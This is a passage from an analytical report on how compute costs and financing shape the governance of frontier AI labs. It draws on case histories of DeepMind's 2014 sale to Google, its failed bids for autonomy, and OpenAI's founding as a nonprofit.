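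Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Later figures differ on how close that forecast came. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows the compute used to train leading language models growing fivefold a year since 2020, while chip performance per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year. Together these imply that spending grows about 3.4 times a year, close to Epoch AI's own figure of 3.5. However, Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI data up to July 2026 and finds that the costliest run is only about ten times as expensive as GPT-4's, which implies that the cost doubled each year. The chart may well understate the rise, because it includes only models with cost estimates and labs disclose little about their newest ones.

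The final training run is now a small part of what a lab pays for, because the lab also needs compute for experiments and for answering its users. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so 1.9 gigawatts would cost about $70 billion to build.

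### Who owns the compute and who pays for it

Universities and governments now produce few of the leading models. *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which attributes nearly 90% of the notable models released in 2024 to industry. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

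The table below combines usage figures from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with ownership information from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The unit is the equivalent of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Lab | Compute used at the end of 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents (90% range) | Who owns most of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.7 (1.3–2.2) | Cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
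| Google DeepMind | 1.6 (1.0–2.5) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (0.8–1.7) | Cloud companies, mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 (0.6–1.6) | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 (0.6–0.7) | The company itself |

Elon Musk's xAI was the only major stand-alone lab that owned most of its compute, and SpaceX has since bought it. Every lab in the table therefore either rents compute from very large companies or belongs to one.

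In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the hyperscalers' expected AI spending for the year at nearly $700 billion, and by June Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected more than $1 trillion for 2027. Epoch AI also expected their capital spending to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Capital markets can therefore put pressure even on a lab with a rich parent, because the parent has to justify the spending to its own shareholders and lenders.

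The independent labs have raised sums that no charity could match. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 (Your AI Reference, 2026). Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a $965 billion valuation (Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*). Its stock market listing in November, together with a private sale of shares to seven technology companies, left it with about $117 billion after fees (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Anthropic has also committed roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within twelve months of 30 September 2026.

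### How cost could decide who is in charge

The high cost of compute doesn't explain why a company has one kind of board and not another. Research on organisations offers three mechanisms that could connect cost to board structure: dependence on suppliers, imitation, and selection.

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the management scholars Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argue that an organisation that needs a resource comes under the influence of whoever supplies it, an idea known as resource dependence. The influence is greater if the resource is vital, if the supplier can decide who gets it and how they use it, and if there are few alternatives. All three apply strongly to compute, because frontier labs cannot work without it, its owners choose their customers, and five companies hold most of it.

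Influence of this kind doesn't require votes. In April 2026 Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion, $10 billion immediately and $30 billion subject to milestones, according to Fortune (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie the $30 billion to revenue targets. A company that has to reach a revenue target to receive its next payment has a reason to release a model sooner. Zinner cautions that the existence of such contractual rights does not show that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic.

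Lenders can also gain control if a company stops paying. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion that investors committed to lend for the purchase of Google-designed chips for Anthropic's use. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the equipment, guarantees $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. Anthropic's board keeps its freedom as long as the payments continue, but it would lose control of the equipment after a default.

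Pfeffer and Salancik also expected organisations to resist dependence by finding other suppliers, signing long contracts or merging. The labs have done all three. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and in 2026 it agreed to rent an entire data centre from its competitor xAI. OpenAI, which once relied on Microsoft, has signed deals with Google and Amazon.

The suppliers also need the labs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If the two labs started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years. Epoch AI offers this only as a naive illustration, but a cloud company that relied on two customers for most of its business would find it hard to dictate terms to either.

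*The Iron Cage Revisited*, a 1983 article by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, gives three reasons why organisations in the same field come to look alike even when this doesn't make them work better. Governments and powerful partners push them in the same direction, managers who are unsure what to do copy organisations that seem successful, and professionals with the same training bring the same ideas to each employer. Frontier labs draw on a small circle of Delaware lawyers, venture investors and banks, so all three pressures plausibly apply to them.

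The labs' share structures show signs of imitation. Anthropic's founders kept control at the listing through a special share, and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with arrangements at other founder-led companies. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of shares. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in 2025, four years after Anthropic chose that form. This last example is weak support for the structural explanation, because imitation can make labs alike even if cost doesn't decide what they copy. If OpenAI was copying Anthropic, the 2021 decision by Anthropic's founders affected another lab as well as their own.

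The strongest mechanism is selection. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later joined Google DeepMind, argued in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that people can be free to choose while competition still determines the overall result, because those who refuse a more powerful arrangement lose ground to military and economic rivals who adopt it. By this argument, AI founders may choose any legal form they like, but only companies whose form lets them raise enough money will still be at the frontier a few years later.

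At the growth rates above, this could happen quickly. Suppose a nonprofit lab matches the frontier today and its donations stay level. Its compute still grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year because chips improve, but the compute behind leading models grows fivefold. The lab falls behind by a factor of 3.4 each year and after three years has about one thirty-eighth of the compute it needs to keep up. Even if its donors double their gifts every year, after three years it has only about a fifth of what it needs. Excellent staff and an admirable charter would not close a gap of that size.

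The need to pay for compute eliminates organizational forms that cannot raise enough money, but it does not determine which of the others survive. An ordinary company, a subsidiary, a public benefit corporation with a trust and a company under a nonprofit parent have all raised enough so far, though they differ a great deal in who can dismiss the chief executive.

### The political-economy version

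Some critics of the industry argue more broadly that the ownership of infrastructure shapes AI whatever happens inside any one company. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, argues that AI is shaped by a small group of firms that control the cloud infrastructure, data and labour needed to build it at scale. In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, she says these firms have also influenced research for more than a decade, including researchers' career incentives and ideas of what counts as the leading edge. The result is a push for ever larger systems, which only the same firms can supply.

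Kim reaches a similar view by comparing AI with the early internet. An American defence agency set the research agenda for the internet's predecessor, universities built its technical foundations, and companies later worked within a public framework. With AI, private firms built the foundations before governments had a role in them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) applies the political economist Susan Strange's idea of structural power, the capacity to shape the frameworks within which others act. On this account, even entirely independent trustees might have little room to act, because the owners of finance and infrastructure have already set the conditions under which the lab can operate.

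This version treats the cost of compute as something that firms helped to create. If companies rich in data centres steered research towards methods that need data centres, the cost could have turned out differently. Myers West argues that there is "nothing inevitable" about the technology's direction, and Herrera draws on Pierson's work on path dependence. Their position is closer to the lock-in account than it first appears, but it emphasises the choices of a whole industry over many years rather than a few founders' choice of legal form.

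The evidence for the claim about steering is thin. Myers West's piece is a short contribution to a policy discussion, and Herrera describes his propositions as conceptual, not empirically validated. The push towards scale also has a simpler explanation. Amodei and Hernandez had already observed in 2018 that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance, so a public laboratory that wanted the best model would have wanted more chips too. The argument is better at explaining who was in a position to benefit when scale turned out to matter.

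### Four predictions

To be worth testing, the structural explanation has to rule something out. Put strictly, it leads to four predictions.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| Labs without a rich backer leave the frontier | A lab that lives on gifts or modest investment keeps producing leading models |
| Every lab that stays ties itself to a large cloud or chip company | A leading lab gets its compute from suppliers that hold no stake in it and give it no financial support |
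| Control follows money | The people who supply most of the capital cannot choose the board, and the board acts against their wishes |
| The founding form makes no difference in the end | Labs with similar bills still differ in who can dismiss their leaders or stop a model, and the difference goes back to how they began |

A list of today's frontier labs could seem to confirm the prediction about rich backers even if it were false, because the list leaves out labs that ran short of money. A fair test would follow every lab that existed at an earlier date, including those that failed.

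Nearly every lab already has ties to a large technology company, as the table of compute owners shows, but this does little to settle the dispute because both sides accept that every lab needed a supplier. The prediction about founding forms needs a date for "in the end". Otherwise, a structuralist could explain away every surviving difference by saying that the pressure needs more time. Late 2026 is a reasonable date for a first verdict, since compute bills have already multiplied many times over and two of the three leading labs have rewritten their structures to raise money.

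If control means votes, the current evidence goes against the prediction. After Anthropic's listing, Amazon held 14.6% of its stock and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. Microsoft held slightly more of OpenAI than the nonprofit did when the reorganisation closed, yet the nonprofit appoints every director. If control also includes payment conditions, delivery schedules and the threat of default, the prediction is much harder to dismiss. It is also harder to check, because a board that anticipates its suppliers' wishes leaves no record of a conflict.

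### Could a lab do without the money?

The best-known objection to the cost argument is that if a good model costs as little to train as DeepSeek's V3, a nonprofit could afford to train one. In December 2024 the Chinese lab reported that V3's final training run had cost about $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That is about a seventh of what Cottier and colleagues estimated for GPT-4, and many people concluded that the labs spending more had been wasting their money.

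DeepSeek said in its report that its figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure was also a rental price that excluded the cost of buying chips. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final run. Followers may need fewer experiments because they can learn from what the leaders have tried. If so, they should be able to devote a larger share of their research compute to final training runs. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in the stock market filings of two other Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax fitted the pattern and Z.ai did not, and Epoch AI judged the evidence inconclusive.

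Greater efficiency also does not reduce the cost of staying in the lead. A leading lab can use the same techniques and spend what it saves on a larger model. Axios noted that the cost of computing was falling sharply while total spending kept rising, because usage grew even faster. Followers also work with far fewer resources. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

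DeepSeek also had a rich backer, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, which it grew out of. But its models have stayed fairly close to the best for much less money, so a lab that accepts being somewhat behind needs far less outside capital. The structural explanation assumes that a lab will try to lead, and the need for billions came from that decision. OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders chose to lead partly because they believed that a lab had to be at the frontier to influence how AI turned out. Cost then narrowed their options, but a founder who cared more about independence than about leading could have chosen differently.

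### What investors get for their money

The more serious objection is that needing money does not determine which rights investors receive in return. It is more serious because it accepts all the structural account's claims about cost. Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom, bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares, all of them non-voting, in the private sale alongside its listing. They may not have wanted votes, since influence over a customer or competitor can attract the attention of competition authorities. Members of the public did get votes, but the founders' special share outweighs all of those votes combined.

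Investors in technology companies have grown used to such terms. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's data on technology listings since 1980. In the three years after listing, companies with several classes of shares outperformed similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points, while companies with a single class underperformed similar stocks by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies can demand the most control, so the data don't show that founder control causes high returns. But they help explain why buyers accept weak votes when they expect a company to do well.

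A lab can also borrow, and the interest rates on Anthropic's debt give a rough idea of what a supplier's support is worth. Investors lent $24 billion at 5.75% with Broadcom's guarantee and $4.5 billion at 8.5% without it. The unguaranteed lenders are also last in line for repayment, so the guarantee saves at most 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. That is small beside a compute bill of close to $40 billion a year. For a lab in Anthropic's position, borrowing that much without a supplier's backing would have been expensive but not obviously impossible.

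Supporters of the structural explanation can reply that these generous terms reflect an unusually good moment. Mowshowitz calculates from Anthropic's filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it, and that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. A lab in that position can choose its investors. If its revenue fell while the lease payments continued, it would have to take whatever terms it could get, and lenders might ask for board seats. No leading independent lab has yet been through a long shortage of capital with its governance intact, so the reply is untested.

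The terms investors have fought over so far suggest they care more about returns than votes. OpenAI's investors made their 2024 funding conditional on ending the profit caps. The caps have since gone, but the nonprofit still appoints the board. Anthropic never capped returns, and its investors accepted a trust that elects most of the directors. Two companies with a shared history are a small sample, but they fit a narrower structural claim better than the strict one. The narrower claim is that the cost of compute makes it very hard for a lab to limit investors' profits, but leaves founders more room to decide who chooses the board.

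## Was the sale of DeepMind to Google a turning point?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders kept the power to choose directors from their investors. DeepMind's founders gave up that power in January 2014, when they sold the company to Google for about $650 million, and then spent more than five years trying to win part of it back. The sale may have fixed how the lab is governed. Alternatively, Google or a similar firm may have been bound to take control eventually, in which case the founders' decision affected only the timing.

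The fullest account is *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours and let him comment on the draft, which could have biased the book in his favour. But Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that Hassabis disliked the chapter on his attempts to get out of Google, and Mallaby published it anyway. Parts of the story can also be checked against press reports from 2021 and 2023.

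### The options in 2013

DeepMind's founders started with very little money and gave up much of their company before they built anything. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), the investor Peter Thiel and his venture capital firm put in £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) in 2010. Mallaby says this bought half the company, and that Hassabis accepted the poor price because nobody else would back an AI start-up so far from having a product.

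By the end of 2012 DeepMind was short of funds and faced much richer competitors. Thiel's fund had stopped investing. *Book review*, a detailed review of Mallaby's book, attributes this to cost and to AI having become too mainstream for investors who liked to bet against the crowd. Meanwhile the three researchers behind AlexNet had put themselves up for auction. DeepMind bid but soon dropped out, and Google won with a bid of $44 million, nearly twenty times what Thiel's side had paid for half of DeepMind. Hassabis had always told his staff that the lab would stay independent, because he thought this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Metz and colleagues report that he decided he had no choice but to sell because big companies had begun competing for researchers.

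| Option | What it offered | What stood in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | About $650 million, plenty of compute and agreement to two safety conditions | The founders would no longer own the lab |
| Facebook | A bigger payout to the founders | Mark Zuckerberg would not accept the conditions |
| Elon Musk | A place inside Tesla or SpaceX | Musk had no serious computing power |
| Independence | The founders would stay in charge | Thiel's fund had withdrawn, and nobody had replaced it on the scale required |

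The sources disagree about why Hassabis turned Facebook down. Metz and colleagues say that Zuckerberg refused the founders' conditions. According to Mallaby, Hassabis brought up augmented reality and 3D printing over dinner, found Zuckerberg as excited about them as about AI, and concluded that Zuckerberg did not understand how much AI mattered. Both accounts may be true. If the refused conditions decided it, the founders gave up money for a safety promise, which is strong evidence that governance mattered to them. If the dinner did, they mostly wanted a buyer who shared their view of AI.

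According to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), Musk had invested $5 million in DeepMind when he learned at the end of 2013 that Google meant to buy it. He and a friend, Luke Nosek, tried to raise the money to stop the deal and made their case to Hassabis in an hour-long Skype call. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told him, meaning Larry Page, then Google's chief executive. Hassabis answered that building AI took a lot of computers, which Musk did not have.

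Isaacson writes that Musk and Page argued heatedly about AI replacing humanity at Musk's birthday party in 2013, before the sale. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two people at the party, date the argument to July 2015. If they are right, it can't explain why Musk tried to block the purchase. The bids themselves are better evidence than the motives people have since attributed to the bidders.

It is harder to judge whether DeepMind could have stayed independent. Mallaby thinks it needed too much capital. *Book review* replies that OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough while independent, so it was possible though hard. But Musk helped to start OpenAI in 2015 partly because Google had bought DeepMind, so some of the money for an independent lab existed only because of the sale. The small training runs of 2013 did not require Google, but Hassabis wanted the compute he expected to need later.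 According to *Book review*, he was also tired of spending time on fundraising, though unenthusiastic about joining Google.

DeepMind did well financially from the sale. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Google went on to put nearly $1 billion a year into DeepMind's research in London, more each year than it had paid for the company. He used this to reject the common British complaint that the founders sold too early.

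The founders had real alternatives, but most would have had a similar result. Google, Facebook and Musk would each have made DeepMind part of a larger business controlled by a technology billionaire or his successors. Musk has since merged his own AI company into SpaceX. Which buyer won depended a good deal on chance. Musk told Page about DeepMind, and *Book review* suggests that Musk's boasting about his investment may have prompted Google's interest. But Facebook was also bidding, so DeepMind would probably have found a large buyer even if Musk had kept quiet.

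Under Capoccia and Kelemen's formula, the sale's score depends heavily on how likely the outcome already was. The outcome here is that a larger technology company owns the lab in late 2026. The bidding lasted about thirteen months and the sale took place almost thirteen years ago, which gives a temporal leverage of about 2.5. If the sale raised the probability of that outcome from 0.4 to 0.9, it scores about 1.1. If the probability was already 0.8, because any lab with DeepMind's ambitions needed a rich owner, the same rise to 0.9 scores about 0.2. The evidence on the rival bids points towards the higher starting probability. The score would be much larger if the outcome were ownership by Google in particular.

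### The safety board that met once

DeepMind's founders asked for two things in return for selling the company. Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine able to do anything the human brain can do. What became of the military promise is covered with the other written commitments.

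That board first met at SpaceX on 14 August 2015, nineteen months after Google announced the purchase. Isaacson names Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman among those present, and calls it the "first and only" meeting. Musk decided that the board was worthless. He was not a neutral judge, because he had tried to stop the sale, but the lack of further meetings supports his view.

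The board's membership made failure likely. Page and Schmidt ran the company that the board was meant to check. Musk wanted somebody other than Google to control AI, and within months he and Hoffman were backing OpenAI. Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt the two men had listened to DeepMind's plans while professing good faith and then used them to compete with him. An oversight board needs people who understand the technology and have no stake in it, and in 2015 few such people had enough standing to challenge Google.

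Enforcement was weak too. Sellers are normally the ones to complain when a buyer breaks a promise, but DeepMind's sellers now worked for Google. They could protest or resign, but suing would have put at risk the research they had sold the company to fund. No public authority had attached terms to the sale either. Start-ups with little revenue usually fell below the thresholds for merger review in Britain and the European Union, and no competition authority examined the purchase. DeepMind had been an ordinary company, so it also had no equivalent of the attorneys general who oversee OpenAI's nonprofit.

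### More than five years of talks

The founders then sought a structure with powers of its own. According to Mallaby, one early plan was a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet, which became Google's parent company in 2015, and three independents. If the board decided by majority, each side would have needed two of the independents to outvote the other, so Alphabet could no longer have replaced the lab's leaders on its own. But DeepMind and Alphabet together would have had six votes, so the independents could not have stopped a project that both wanted, even to protect the public.

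In 2016 the two sides got as far as a term sheet, a short and usually non-binding outline of a deal. The timing seemed good because Alphabet was meant to hold businesses such as self-driving cars separately from Google's search and advertising, and Page, who had wanted DeepMind in the first place, ran it. But Sundar Pichai, who had taken over Google, objected that AI was central to Google.

His objection changes the economics of the deal. A parent company can give up control of a side project, keep a share of the profits and lose little. But if the project will run its search engine, advertising and cloud services, giving up control means relying on an outside supplier for what it most needs. In Pfeffer and Salancik's terms, Google would have come to depend on DeepMind, and it could resist this because it owned the lab.

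DeepMind's leaders also looked for money elsewhere. Mallaby reports a plan to raise $5 billion, of which Hoffman committed $1 billion. Mallaby says Google was spending nearly $1 billion a year on the London lab, so Hoffman's pledge would have covered about one year and the full sum about five. But AI costs were rising. If the budget had started at $1 billion and doubled each year, $5 billion would have lasted two and a half years. Google would also have wanted payment for the company. Refunding the purchase price and four years of funding at that rate would have cost about $4.65 billion, leaving about $350 million for research.

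DeepMind's leaders called the body they wanted to create a "global interest company". No British or American statute defines such a form. The name resembles that of Britain's community interest company, a business whose assets are tied to a community purpose, but suggests a larger scale. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, lists a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups among the options DeepMind proposed. Either would have moved the power to appoint the lab's leaders at least partly outside Alphabet. DeepMind's leaders had reasons similar to those of OpenAI's founders but, unlike them, needed an owner's permission.

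A second term sheet, in 2018, included $15 billion over ten years. This averaged $1.5 billion a year, about 50% more than Google was already spending, so the money alone was no great obstacle. But if costs had again started at $1 billion and doubled every year, the $15 billion would have run out after four years, in 2022, when ChatGPT appeared and every lab began to spend far more. A lab that had left on these terms would have had to ask Google for more money just when Google was most afraid of losing the race. This is only an illustration, because an independent DeepMind could have sought other investors by then, as Anthropic did.

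The 2018 deal also collapsed. In August 2019 DeepMind placed its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman on leave after controversy over some of the projects he led, according to *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (Turner and Bergen, 2019). A company spokeswoman said he was taking time out after ten hectic years. He moved to a policy job at Google that December, the same month Page gave up running Alphabet and Pichai took over the whole group.

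Google ended the negotiations in April 2021. The Wall Street Journal's *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy* confirms that senior managers had sought more independence for years and that Google called off the talks. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* pointed to an underlying commercial tension, since Google was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted to make money from its research. The 2021 reports support the outline of Mallaby's story, but the sums and the names of the backers come from his book.

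Singh also reports that an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work, replacing the plan for shared control. In 2014, seven years earlier, the founders had been promised a board independent of Google.

### How ownership held the arrangement in place

DeepMind sold itself to Google because it lacked money and compute. By the time it held talks about leaving, wealthy backers were willing to put billions into the lab, but Alphabet had to agree and did not. By then, ownership was the reproduction mechanism, meaning it kept DeepMind inside Alphabet.

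The sale tied DeepMind to Google through several legal channels. Alphabet could appoint and dismiss DeepMind's board, so no internal vote could take the company out of the group. Under British patent and copyright law, inventions and code that employees produce as part of their normal duties generally belong to the employer, so founders who left would have lost access to the software, the models and the unpublished research. Anyone who left would also have needed to find compute. Employment contracts can also delay people who want to join or start a competitor. English courts enforce non-compete clauses that go no further than reasonably necessary to protect the employer's business, whereas California makes almost all of them void. DeepMind's staff in London were therefore easier to keep than Google's own researchers in Mountain View.

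These channels bind the organisation much more tightly than they bind its members. Suleyman now runs AI at Microsoft. David Silver, a central figure in much of DeepMind's best-known work, has started his own company with venture money. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for predicting the shapes of proteins, went to Anthropic in June 2026. The founders needed Alphabet's permission because they planned for the whole lab to leave together with its work. Individuals can leave without anyone's consent, and Google loses their talent when they do, but the same people remain in charge of the lab.

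After the talks ended, Google was free to reorganise DeepMind. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams* (Alba and Love, 2023) reported that Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, in April 2023 to speed up its progress. The two groups had been rivals and worked eight time zones apart. Mallaby admires the result because the merged lab overtook OpenAI in about two and a half years. Hassabis ended up running a larger lab that was closer to the centre of Google's business. The separate organisation he had tried to protect disappeared, but his personal influence grew, which may be why he stayed.

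In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became the lab's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations from California as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers saw a further loss of independence. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google disputed this, saying that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy and that Hassabis would stay in London. The engineers spoke anonymously during a bad year for the lab, and some of their complaints concern workload and late models. But Google's reply describes its current policy, which it could change without anyone else's consent.

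Some staff have begun to seek influence that does not depend on Google's goodwill. A group in London started a union drive in May 2026, which Nolan calls the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. Under British law, a union can apply for compulsory recognition if the employer refuses, so the staff have a legal route that the founders lacked. However, compulsory recognition covers pay, hours and holidays, and would not let staff choose the lab's leaders or stop a model.

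Only some of what the founders agreed to in 2014 persisted under pressure. Google kept its ownership despite a determined campaign by the lab's own leaders, who had outside money behind them. But ownership is easy to keep when the owner also funds the lab, so this is little evidence of whether founders can bind investors. The independent safety board is a better test because it was the part of the deal meant to bind Google, and it did not survive its first meeting.

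### Accident or interest?

A reader could conclude from the two term sheets that DeepMind came close to independence and that the outcome depended on a few people. According to *Book review*, Suleyman was the DeepMind leader most eager to press Google for an ethics and safety board, but he lacked the political skill to get one. His leave in 2019 removed the board's strongest advocate. Also according to the review, Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin had a better sense of where AI was going than Pichai did, but they were too little involved in running the company to overrule him. If Page had stayed in daily charge, or Suleyman had avoided the controversy, someone might have signed one of the term sheets.

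The dates do not fit this argument well. Suleyman went on leave after the 2018 term sheet, and the effort had already failed once by then. Pichai's objection also predated both men's departures and did not depend on them. Each of DeepMind's successes gave the lab's leaders more standing to demand independence and Google more reason to refuse it. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and by 2020 another of its systems had largely solved the problem of predicting protein shapes.

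DeepMind's three failed attempts to reach a deal with Google are only modest evidence that Google was always very likely to refuse. If DeepMind had a one in three chance of a deal in each of 2016, 2018 and 2021, it would still have failed all three times in about 30% of cases. If its chance was one in twenty each time, it would have failed all three times in about 86% of cases. The failures therefore favour the second possibility by roughly three to one. The true ratio is probably lower, because the same people sat on both sides throughout and the attempts were not independent.

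Google's treatment of labs it does not own is more telling evidence. It is one of Anthropic's largest backers, yet it cannot choose most of that company's directors. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that when Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop, an independent public benefit corporation, Google agreed to be an investor and cloud provider. That is close to the relationship DeepMind's leaders had asked for. Alphabet even allowed an AI drug discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis leads. Google therefore does not need control of every lab it funds, but it insisted on controlling DeepMind, which its own products were coming to rely on.

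This is evidence that Pichai's objection was the main reason for the refusal, and it counts against the strict structural view that whoever supplies the money must end up in control. The difference between Anthropic and DeepMind goes back to January 2014, when DeepMind was sold to Google. DeepMind's leaders were asking Google to return control they had already sold, while Anthropic's founders still owned the company Google wanted to invest in.

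The talks from 2015 to 2021 fit the definition of a near miss only loosely. They lasted about as long as the time that has passed since they ended, so the logarithm in Capoccia and Kelemen's formula is close to zero and the episode as a whole can't count as a critical juncture. The 2018 term sheet could count on its own if Alphabet's leaders were seriously prepared to sign it. Records of their discussions that year would settle the point, but nobody has published them. On the available evidence, Alphabet would probably have refused at some stage, and Suleyman's departure seems more likely to have affected when the talks failed than whether they did.

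The finding is firmer for the sale itself. The founders could have chosen another buyer, or possibly none. Their need for capital made some large owner likely, but they did not have to sell every share and accept an advisory board in return. They might have sold a minority stake, or made Google's control conditional on a board with real votes. Two rich companies were bidding against each other when the founders negotiated, which gave them a stronger position than they ever had again.

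## Why did OpenAI begin as a nonprofit, and why did it change?

OpenAI's founders started it mainly because Google had bought DeepMind. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that nobody could stop people from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. He proposed a project whose technology would belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit", but whose staff could earn as much as those at a successful start-up. In 2019 OpenAI's leaders were still trying to combine a nonprofit with start-up pay.

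Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects those from 2015 to 2019, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) summarises the trial exhibits. These documents show what the founders thought at the time, though each side picked the ones that helped its case. According to Fortune (2026), the jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had filed them too late, so the verdict does not settle what the founders had promised one another.

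### What the founders considered in 2015

In June 2015 Altman suggested a foundation that would own the technology. He, Musk, Bill Gates and two other wealthy founders would decide how to use it in doubtful cases. Researchers would receive shares in Y Combinator, whose value did not depend on what they built. By 20 November the plan was a Delaware nonprofit called YC AI, with bylaws that required the board's consent before anyone released technology that could endanger humanity.

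Musk replied by email that day that it was "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", which OpenAI (2024) now cites against him in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. A C corp is an ordinary American company that pays tax separately from its shareholders. The quotation is accurate, but Musk's complaint was narrower than the title suggests. He thought the lab sounded like a subsidiary of Y Combinator, and that paying people partly in Y Combinator shares muddied their incentives.

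In another email that month, which The Verge summarises, Musk proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", a charity under American tax law, which would keep any surplus in reserve. He began by praising a call with Greg Brockman, another founder. On 22 November, Brockman wrote to Musk about a phone conversation they had just had. If this was the same call, Musk had come round to a nonprofit within two days.

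Setting up an ordinary company alongside a charity was therefore a real option, and the man who expected to pay for most of the project briefly favoured it. If the two had been truly parallel, neither would have controlled the other, and the company could later have sold shares without the charity's approval.

The founders chose the nonprofit partly out of conviction and partly because it helped them hire. In his draft of the launch announcement, Musk admitted that the pay was low compared with what others would offer, and he told Altman that the announcement's whole point was to attract talent. OpenAI first offered researchers $175,000 a year. One scientist it wanted to hire was getting $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares at Google. When Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing counteroffers, OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000. The mission made up part of the remaining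 difference, so the lab filled up with people who had accepted less money because of it and would later be hard to win over to an ordinary company.

### What became of the billion dollars

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought this would sound hopeless beside Google's and Facebook's spending and told them to announce $1 billion, adding, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." OpenAI (2024) says in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In a January 2026 order, reproduced by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers put Musk's total at about $38 million, including $12.7 million for office rent.

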